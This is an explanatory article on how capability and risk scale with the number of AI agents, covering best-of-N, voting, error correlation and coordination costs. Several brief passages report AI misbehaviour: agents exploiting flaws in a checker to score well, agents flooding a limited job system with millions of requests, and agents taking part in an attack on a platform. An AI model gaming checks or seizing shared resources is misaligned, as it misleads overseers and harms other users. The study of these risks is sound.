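# How capability and risk grow as the number of AI agents increases

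## What it means for capability and risk to scale with the number of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. It calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and uses the results to choose its next action. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that work on the same task or in the same environment. Developers now run such systems with hundreds or thousands of agents. One claim about these systems is that as the number of agents (N) rises, capability grows more slowly than N, while risk grows faster than N. Either half of this claim may be wrong, and the answer depends a good deal on how capability and risk are defined.

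### Copies, teams and topologies

A family that needs a flat in a new city might hand the search to AI agents. A single agent reads listings, writes to landlords and recommends a flat. With ten agents, the family could give them all the same instructions, keep them apart and look at ten recommendations at the end. The agents would then be independent copies. If the family instead let them message each other and share a file of landlords they had already contacted, they would be a team.

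A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four topologies. In an independent topology, each agent reports to an aggregator and has no contact with the others. In a centralised topology, a coordinator assigns each of the other agents part of the task and collects their findings, and those agents don't communicate with each other. In a decentralised topology, every agent can message every other agent. A hybrid topology has a coordinator and some direct links between the other agents.

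The term "independent" doesn't specify what happens to the agents' outputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the aggregator joined all the outputs together without voting on them or comparing them. In best-of-N, by contrast, a checker scores all N attempts and keeps only the top one.

### What counts as capability

People use the word "capability" for at least four quantities. The first is the quality of the best result, such as the best flat that anyone found. The second is the share of tasks solved, such as how many families out of a hundred end up with a flat that meets their requirements. The third is the time needed, and the fourth is the amount of work done, such as listings read, letters sent or tokens consumed (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

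The amount of work agents do can grow much faster than the quality of the result. Suppose each copy reads 40 listings and returns one flat, whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The expected quality of the best flat among N is then 100 × N/(N+1), which gives 50 for one agent, 91 for ten, 99 for a hundred and 99.9 for a thousand. The number of listings read grows linearly, from 40 to 400 to 4,000 to 40,000, and a dashboard that tracked only activity would show just this growth. Going from ten agents to a thousand multiplies the work by a hundred but improves the family's expected flat by only about nine points.

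Real systems show the same gap in a milder form. *EMS* (2026) describes a voting method that stops calling agents once a majority is secure. It reports that, on a set of hard science questions, increasing the pool from 9 to 13 agents raised token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 1.52%.

The time saved by adding agents is easily mistaken for an improvement in quality. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small organisation, with a chief agent that hires up to eight specialists. When they let a single agent think for longer, until it had used as many output tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain in score. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time, according to the latency the researchers derived. So most of the gain in quality came from using more tokens, and the organisation helped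 mainly by using them in parallel. Whether a team does better also depends on the deadline. On one long-task benchmark, the organisations lagged at first while they hired and planned, and those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent only after about 0.4 hours.

This does not make speed less valuable than capability. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that in some fields, most obviously AI research, speed can lead to greater capability. A group of agents that runs experiments faster does not become smarter itself, but it might help produce a smarter next model.

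### What counts as risk

Risk is also ambiguous, because it can mean the probability of at least one incident or the expected number of incidents. Suppose each agent in the flat search independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a deposit to a fraudster. With N agents, the probability of at least one such incident is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% for ten agents, 63% for a thousand and 99.995% for ten thousand. The expected number of incidents is N/1,000, which is 0.01, 1 and 10 respectively.

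The probability of at least one incident levels off as the number of agents grows because it cannot exceed 1. This makes it nearly useless for comparing large systems, since fraud is almost certain whether the expected number of frauds is ten or a thousand. It is still the right measure for failures so severe that they could happen only once, for which the expected number of incidents is irrelevant.

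Expected harm depends on the number of incidents and the damage each one does, and that damage can itself depend on N. In the team with the shared file, suppose one agent enters a fraudulent listing. The others trust the file, so all N agents send a deposit. If each agent is equally likely to make such an entry, the expected number of bad entries grows in proportion to N. Each bad entry leads to N lost deposits, so expected harm grows with N squared. An auditor would therefore find linear or quadratic growth depending on whether they counted bad entries or lost money.

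Only the fraudster in that story has bad intentions. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues more generally that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics through communication, imitation, strategic influence and coordination. Testing agents one at a time would miss these dynamics.

The number of agents alone does not determine the risk either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports a test in which the same agents worked in sequence and only their order changed. With the small model Llama 3B, the system's approval rate varied by up to 59 percentage points. This result comes from one weak model in one kind of chain, and a stronger model may vary less. But it shows that a safety result for ten agents needs to specify how they are arranged.

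### The two exponents

A convenient way to write down growth with N is a power law:

C(N) = C(1) × N^α and R(N) = R(1) × N^β

Here C is a stated measure of capability and R is expected incidents or expected harm. The capability exponent α is 1 if doubling the number of agents doubles capability. If α is below 1, capability grows sublinearly, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. The risk exponent β works the same way, and if it is above 1, risk grows superlinearly. With two measurements, the estimate of either exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of outcomes divided by the logarithm of the ratio of agent numbers.

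If α = 0.6 and β = 1, multiplying the number of agents by ten raises capability by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and risk by a factor of 10. Risk per unit of capability therefore rises by a factor of about 2.5. If β = 2 instead, risk rises by a factor of 100, and risk per unit of capability by a factor of about 25.

The first of these results is more important because it requires nothing unusual. Each agent carries the same small, independent risk as before, yet the risk per unit of capability still rises as the system grows. In general, this ratio scales as N^(β−α), so it rises with N whenever β is larger than α. Superlinear risk makes it rise faster but isn't required. When α is larger than β, adding agents lowers the risk per unit of capability.

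The value 0.6 is an illustration, but a plausible one. According to Understanding AI, Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that the parallelisation parameter for one recent model's agent groups is between 0.5 and 0.7. This parameter describes how much effective effort parallel work yields. The exponent for the best result reached is a different quantity and may be far lower.

One weakness of the ratio is that it treats every unit of capability as equally valuable. The last two points on a test may be worth more than the first fifty if they are the difference between an unsolved problem and a solved one. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring performance gains to offset the added resource use and misalignment, though someone still has to decide what a gain is worth.

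Growth can also follow curves other than a power law. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed amount of capability, whereas on a power law it multiplies capability by a fixed factor. On a saturating curve, capability approaches a ceiling. The table shows one curve of each type, with constants chosen so that all three give the same capability at one agent and at ten.

| Agents | Power law, α = 0.6 | Logarithmic | Saturating, ceiling of 5 |
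|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |

A comparison of one agent with ten could not distinguish these three curves. At a thousand agents, if risk grows only in proportion to N, risk per unit of capability is about 16 times its single-agent value on the power law, 100 times on the logarithmic curve and 200 times on the saturating one. On the last two curves, α shrinks as N grows, so any quoted value holds only over the measured range.

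A single system can follow all three curves at once, depending on what one measures. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, build a mathematical model of agents that search together for a way through a multi-step task. Useful work follows a power law in N. The probability of success follows

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × N^(−g)

where g measures the gain from collaboration, so that each doubling of N multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^(−g). Close to the starting size this looks logarithmic, and for large N it saturates at 1. These are assumptions about how search works, which the two researchers present as a toy theory. Still, the model explains how one person can report steady scaling and another a plateau without either being wrong.

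### The optimistic view and its tests

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the same question to a language model up to 40 times and took a majority vote (for code, they picked the answer most similar to the rest). Accuracy rose on every benchmark they tried. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 went from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored on a single try. The researchers concluded that "simply adding more instantiated LLM agents is what you need".

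Li and colleagues' results are more modest than their title suggests. Going from 35% to 59% with 40 times the agents corresponds to an α of about 0.14. Across their main results, α ranges from roughly 0.02 to 0.3, while token use grew in proportion to N. They also found that gains tapered off on the hardest version of a synthetic arithmetic task. Their "agents" were mostly single queries to a model, with no tools and no environment to react to, so they barely meet the definition at the top of this section.

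Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried actual collaboration. They arranged GPT-3.5 agents in networks, with an "actor" at each node to produce a piece of work and a "critic" on each link to demand improvements. The networks ran from 1 to 64 nodes. With every node linked to every other, 64 nodes need 2,016 critics, so the largest network had over two thousand agents. Average quality rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, and the researchers named this a "collaborative scaling law". It is a logistic function of the logarithm of network size n:

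f(n) = d + c / (1 + e^(−k(log n − m)))

Here d is the starting level, c the total gain, m the position of the steep part and k its steepness. Most networks saturated at around a hundred agents. "Law" is a strong word for this, because the formula has four free constants for each topology and doubling from 1 to 64 gives only seven sizes to fit them to. The two optimistic papers also disagree. Qian and colleagues found that majority voting added only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents, although both groups' tests included GPT-3.5 and the exam-question set MMLU.

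Later work on multi-step tasks did not support a general rule. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied voting to a web-browsing agent, sampling N candidate actions at each step and executing the most popular one. On one benchmark, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, so the scaling exponent was negative, probably because candidates that meant the same thing in different words split the vote. On another benchmark, going from ten candidates to twenty brought almost no gain. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on six multi-step benchmarks, using equal computing budgets, and found an average change of −0.3%.

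The effect of adding agents also depends on training. The organisation that Zarov and colleagues built beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks when it ran on the model they had trained for it. The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. An exponent measured on models that were not trained to work together may therefore be a poor guide to models that were. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also criticises the literature for lacking a shared unit to compare papers that report that ten agents helped with papers that report that ten did not.

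In the notation above, the hypothesis is that α is below 1 for a stated measure of capability and β is above 1 for a stated measure of risk. The evidence so far seems to support the claim about α for test scores but leaves it open for some kinds of work. The claim about β needs separate evidence, and the flat search shows only that superlinear harm is possible.

This question is pressing because agents already work in much larger groups than have been measured. OpenAI has put about 10,000 agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and in July 2026 hundreds of its agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published multi-agent data on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, and they argue that the safety of a small group does not establish the safety of a large one. The size of the gap supports their argument,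 because 10,000 agents is 625 times as many as 16, and over that range an error of 0.5 in β changes the predicted growth in risk by a factor of 25.

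## Independent copies: why each extra attempt adds less

Independent copies are the simplest way to use many agents. They don't interact, so coordination can't slow them down. Each extra copy still adds less than the one before, both because later attempts rarely beat the best earlier one and because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Keeping the best attempt

In best-of-N, the user keeps whichever attempt a checker scores highest. On a pass-or-fail task, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

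P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 40% for ten attempts, 92% for fifty and 99.4% for a hundred. An extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so attempt N + 1 adds p × (1 − p)^N. The first attempt adds 5 percentage points, the 51st adds 0.4 and the 101st adds 0.03.

Even this overestimates the gain on most tests, because p differs between tasks. If a model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts has a 30% chance on every task, ten attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the rest would gain nothing from extra attempts. Real models fall in between. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 fairly small models. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a single copy was right 34.3%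 of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of problems. If every problem had been equally hard, 30 copies would have solved practically all of them. The measured rise corresponds to a capability exponent α of about 0.14.

Other tasks have a graded score. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

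μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best score grows very slowly with N because high scores quickly become rare. The best of N attempts lies near the score that a single attempt has a 1/N chance of exceeding. The chance of exceeding the mean by u standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N). *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approximation is somewhat too high at the values of N people use. The table gives the approximate and exact values, and the last column applies the exact ones to a task with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

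| Attempts | √(2 ln N) | Exact value | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 82.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 88.5 |

Each row uses ten times as many attempts as the one above it. The first tenfold increase adds 15 points and the last adds 6. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, α is about 0.04.

When attempts are independent and equally good on average, the expected improvement shrinks with every attempt for any score distribution with a finite mean, not only the bell curve. The eleventh attempt, for example, has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the ten before it. If scores can't be negative, α for the best score therefore can't exceed 1. How far below 1 it falls depends on how common exceptional attempts are. If the chance of exceeding a score x falls only as 1/x², the expected best grows roughly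 as √N, which makes α about 0.5. The expected best might grow this way in a search for a rare breakthrough, but it can't keep doing so on a test with a maximum score of 100.

### What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Both formulas assume that the checker can recognise the best attempt. Suppose that, on the task with a 5% success rate, the checker passes every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, about five correct ones and nearly five wrong ones pass. A user who picks at random among those gets a correct one about 51% of the time, instead of 99.4% with a perfect checker. More attempts wouldn't help, because both groups grow at the same rate.

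When attempts get graded scores, picking the highest score favours attempts that the checker overrates. If the checker's random error is as large as the spread in true scores in the table's example, the winner of 100 attempts gets a score of 85, but its true score is about 68. A perfect checker would have picked an attempt with a true score of 75.

Agents can also find flaws in the checker. On two of their tasks, both of which involved writing fast code for graphics processors, Wang and colleagues excluded runs that exploited known flaws in the checker. If each attempt has a small chance q of finding such a flaw, the chance that at least one of N attempts finds one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Best-of-N would then probably select that attempt, since a cheat tends to score well.

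### Voting without a checker

When nobody can check the answers, the usual alternative is a vote. The case for voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, err independently and are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time with 101 voters.

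Copies of one model differ from Condorcet's jury because they all have the same tendencies, even though they answer each question separately. As more copies vote, the winning answer becomes almost certain to be the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured almost exactly this. Going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points on their five tests. The share of questions that at least one of 30 copies got right was 5 to 20 points higher than the share a single copy got right. The copies often produced right answers that lost the vote.

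Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### The effective number of agents

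The effective number of agents expresses the cost of shared errors as a head count. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error contains one term for each agent and one for each ordered pair of agents:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number:

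N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this correction in 1965 for interviews with people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers resemble each other. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
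| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

With ρ = 0.1, 100 agents are worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 10. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small study could easily miss, halves the value of 100 agents. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of language models that grade other models' work. The ceiling holds only for positive correlations. Negative correlations would make errors cancel, and the group would be worth more than the same number of independent agents.

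N_eff measures the benefit of averaging and is a rough guide to the benefit of voting. It doesn't cap the benefit of best-of-N, where a single success is enough. Extra copies can therefore still help when ρ is high, as long as someone can check the answers. A high ρ also makes it more likely that many agents fail at once, which matters for risk.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

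Recent measurements put ρ far above 0.1. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured it for copies of one model and for groups of five different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did the same for Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

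| Study | Agents | ρ | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one model | 0.78 (mean) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 similar-sized models from different developers | 0.54 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 models chosen for their joint accuracy | 0.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 copies of one model | 0.76–0.92 | 1.1–1.3 | 1.1–1.3 |
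| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest models but were not weak. The judges' majority vote matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual 72.0% and the 94% expected from independent judges.

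Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with 174,384 votes by 28 models. They estimated the correlations between models' errors from half of the questions and used them to predict how serious committees' mistakes would be on the other half. Taking shared errors into account raised R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, from 0.840 to 0.967. In their mathematical model, shared errors keep a majority vote's error rate above zero no matter how many voters are added.

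Some of these correlations may be too high. If an answer key is wrong, every model that disagrees with it appears to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič found implausible reference values for 27% of their Fermi problems, and excluding them lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.63 to 0.41. Agents also tend to fail together on hard questions, even without a shared misconception. Kohli checked for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with finer groups.

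The way a model answers also affects how much extra copies help. Most of the models Fortuna and Bertalanič tested had to give an answer before explaining it. The two that reasoned first had a lower average ρ (0.66 against 0.81), and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of voters rose from one to 30. Reasoning probably gives copies more ways to differ. Making the output more random worked less well. For one model, it lowered ρ without improving the vote, because it only added different wrong answers.

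It isn't clear whether using models from different developers solves the problem. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, proposes giving each model family one vote, so that a large family of near-copies can't outvote the others. But on Fermi problems, *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear sign that models of the same family were more alike than others. Mixing models still helped on these problems. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, five models from different developers made smaller errors together than the best of them did alone. On questions with one right answer, both of their five-model groups did better than their average member but worse than their best.

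### Five hundred agents in a simulated economy

These studies stop at 30 agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) went up to 500 agents, which decided at each step whether to work and how much of their money to spend. Their decisions moved prices and wages, which influenced later decisions, so the agents were not strictly independent. In SaMAS, an earlier simulation system by two of the same researchers, going from 100 to 500 agents raised the realism of the economy's ups and downs from 81.8% to 82.0%, while diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%.

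Diversity here means the estimated number of distinct patterns of behaviour in the population divided by the number of agents. It fell because the number of agents grew fivefold while the number of distinct patterns grew nearly fourfold, from about 43 to about 167. The extra variety did almost nothing to make the economy more realistic.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small change in realism to the way such systems save tokens. The systems periodically condense each agent's history into a short summary, which blurs the differences between agents. In their new system, each agent also keeps a small numerical record of its attitude to losses and risk. The same increase in agents raised that system's realism from 82.9% to 85.3%, although α is still only about 0.02. But the two systems may differ in other ways, and the earlier system's change of 0.2 points may well be noise. The result is good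 evidence that realism barely grew in the earlier system, but weaker evidence that the summaries were the reason.

### Many small teams

If independent copies bring diminishing returns, it might be better to use some of the agents to strengthen each attempt. Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, including formal mathematical proofs, locating the source of groundwater pollution, designing a stiff beam and exploiting an old browser vulnerability. Their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. For each task, the researchers collected about 100 independent runs and about ten runs by teams of ten. Team members shared an online forum but had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was the best score of any member.

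The gains from adding independent agents levelled off early. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 achieved, and 50 achieved 81% to 100%. When the researchers divided the 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result, it beat the independent agents' score on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams' average advantage was 27%, but it falls to about 12% without the mathematical proofs task, on which the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the independent agents scored 19.0.

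One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten, which scored 8% to 30% higher on all four tasks tested. On two of the tasks, the large team also scored below the best of 100 independent agents. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, so the additional 36 agents seem to have done harm, perhaps because of communication overhead. The evidence for this decline is thin, because there were only two runs at each of these sizes, and just one run of 100 agents on one task. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also showed each agent only the newest posts and those it hadn't read, while agents in teams of up to ten saw the whole index.

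To explain these results, Wang and colleagues extend the formula for the best score. A budget of B agents buys B/k teams of size k. If one team's score has mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the best team is expected to score

μ_k + σ_k√(2 ln(B/k))

Independent agents (k = 1) get the most from the second term because they make the most attempts, but each attempt has a low mean. One large team (k = B) makes a single attempt, so its second term is zero. Small teams make fewer attempts than independent agents, but each has a higher mean. They lose little from the second term because the hundredth attempt adds so little. Going from 100 attempts to ten reduces that term by only about one standard deviation.

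The model works well on a task of classifying the nodes in a network. Single agents had a mean score of 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Using exact values instead of the square root approximation, the model predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

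The model correctly predicted whether teams or individuals would win on nine of the 12 tasks. On the other three, it predicted that individuals would win, but teams did. The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores often don't. On a task about placing advertisements, many runs failed badly, which inflated the standard deviation. The model therefore predicts a score of about 107 for the best of 100 agents, on a scale that ends at 100, when the real figure was 77.3. On one of the graphics-processor tasks, individual agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling, and the model predicted a 0.8% advantage for teams when the measured advantage was 39.8%. The best result depends on how often an attempt turns out exceptionally well, which can't be determined from the mean and spread alone.

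Teams also helped less with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across eight of the tasks, teams of ten were ahead on three, tied on three and mostly behind on two. When a task is easy for a model, single agents already do well and their results vary little, so a team adds little. Small teams may therefore become less useful on today's tests as models improve, though perhaps not on harder ones.

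In the browser task, a single agent reached an average of 3.75 out of 16 successive milestones, while the best of ten teams reached 7. This gap matters for safety because, as Wang and colleagues warn, tests of single agents may understate what groups can do.

### When independent copies beat a team

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2026) used the same 27B model and found that independent copies did better. The agents wrote programs to play 34 video games, covering 170 tasks. Each agent could test its program up to eight times, for up to a minute each time. A single run achieved 47.8% of a task's goal on average. The best of two runs achieved 57.8%, the best of three 62.4% and the best of four 65.2%, so the second run added 10 points, the third about 5 and the fourth about 3.

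A team of four had the same total limits on attempts and tokens, but its members reviewed each other's programs halfway through. It scored 59.8%, between the results for two and three independent runs. The team did worse than the best of four independent runs on 48 tasks, better on 27 and equally well on 95.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Qiu and colleagues compared one team with an equal number of independent agents. In the matching comparison from Wang and colleagues, one team of ten beat the best of ten individuals on 8 of 12 tasks, compared with 10 of 12 for ten teams. This comparison is demanding for a team. If scores follow a bell curve, a team of four has to raise the average score by about one standard deviation just to match the best of four separate attempts.

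The teams also worked under different conditions. Wang and colleagues' agents could exchange findings whenever they liked over 12 hours, and the forum attached each agent's current best score to its posts. The game-playing agents had one review, halfway through, and never saw the evaluator's scores. Reviewing used up part of their own token allowance, and some agents never received a valid review. Each task had only one team run, so luck may have affected individual results.

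The missing scores may have mattered most, because a team gains a lot from copying whatever works, and these agents had to judge what worked from recordings of the game. Copying still helped one agent in the game Snake. Its first four programs collected at most two of the six apples it needed, but after it inspected a teammate's program and adopted the same approach, its next program collected all six. The teammate had already collected all six by itself, so the best result among the four agents didn't improve.

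## Coordination costs: why larger teams slow down or get worse

Independent copies waste effort because each one repeats work that others have already done. Agents that divide the work avoid this, but they must keep their parts consistent. The time, tokens and information they lose doing so are the coordination cost. If this cost grows faster than the useful work, adding an agent makes the team slower or its results worse.

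### Where the costs come from

Some steps have to happen in order. In the flat search, ten agents can read listings ten times as fast as one. But nobody can negotiate the rent for a flat before someone has found it, and the family can't sign before the landlord has agreed. Adding agents therefore shortens only the reading.

Agents also have to wait for things that only one of them can use at a time, such as a landlord's phone line. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case from its experiments, in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, which flooded the system. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

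Information also gets lost in messages. An agent can use everything in its own context (the text its model reads before acting), but it usually sends the others only a summary. Anthropic tested this by dividing the facts needed for a decision, such as which property to buy, among groups of four agents. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that revealed the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The test is designed to be hard for groups, so dividing the facts should do less harm in ordinary decisions.

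Even a complete message can go out of date. If two agents read in the shared file that Thursday at five is free, both may book a viewing for that time. Programmers have the same problem when two people edit copies of one file and their changes conflict. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

Finally, a team may have to share a fixed budget. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every system had the same allowance of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns (rounds of reasoning and response), which leaves about 670 tokens for each. Teams with a hybrid topology took 44.3 turns, which leaves about 110. The researchers fitted a formula to the average number of turns:

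turns = 2.72 × (N + 0.5)^1.724

With ten agents, this gives 157 turns of about 30 tokens each, barely enough for a long sentence. They conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents.

That limit depends heavily on the set-up. A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny compared with the 12-hour runs that Wang and colleagues gave their agents. The number of turns also depends on how the agents communicate. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns, while three agents with all-to-all communication took 26.1. A developer who gives every new agent its own budget avoids this particular limit but has to pay for the extra tokens.

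### Two laws from computing

Computer engineers had to deal with waiting and indivisible steps long before language models existed. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can help. If f is the share of the work that can be divided, N processors finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that can be split evenly among agents. With 100 agents, the split work takes 0.95 hours and the whole job takes 5.95 hours, which is 16.8 times as fast. A million agents would still need the other five hours, so the job can never be done more than 20 times as fast.

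Amdahl's law assumes that processors never get in each other's way. In the 1990s, the performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for the cost of keeping them consistent. His universal scalability law gives the throughput of N processors, relative to one, as

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The constant a measures waiting and other work that can't run in parallel, and b measures the work needed to keep each processor consistent with every other one. If b is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with a as the indivisible share. If b is above zero, the last term in the denominator grows roughly with N², while the numerator grows only with N. Throughput then peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and falls after that. The table uses a = 0.05 for both laws and b = 0.001 for Gunther's.

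| Agents | Amdahl's law | Universal scalability law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

With these values, throughput peaks near 31 agents, at about nine times that of one agent. At 100 agents it falls to about 6.3 times, slightly less than with ten, and a thousand agents get less done than one. At ten agents, the two laws still predict almost the same throughput.

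Both laws come from computing, so for agents they are models to test rather than findings, and the constants here are only illustrations. The laws also leave out an important effect, which is that coordination can lower the quality of agents' work as well as its speed. A processor that has to wait for data is slow but still returns the right result, while an agent that works from a poor summary may return a wrong one.

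### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim and colleagues' comparison shows how much the task matters. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, topology and benchmark, using six benchmarks. The average effect of using a team was near zero, but individual results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%. The table shows how two topologies' scores differed from the single agent's, in relative terms.

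| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |

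The financial tasks are easy to divide because one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third the market, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each item that an agent crafts changes the inventory for the next step, so little of the work can be split among agents. The two benchmarks differ in how easily the work can be divided, although they have almost the same score on the researchers' scale of task complexity (0.41 and 0.42).

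The researchers also report that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, a team tends to bring no further gain, because there is less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same. The table fits this fairly well above the threshold, where both topologies lowered the score on all three benchmarks, although agents with all-to-all communication did gain 6% on WorkBench. The threshold is much less informative below 45%, where the results range from +81% to −35%. A low single-agent score leaves room for a team to help but doesn't mean that it will.

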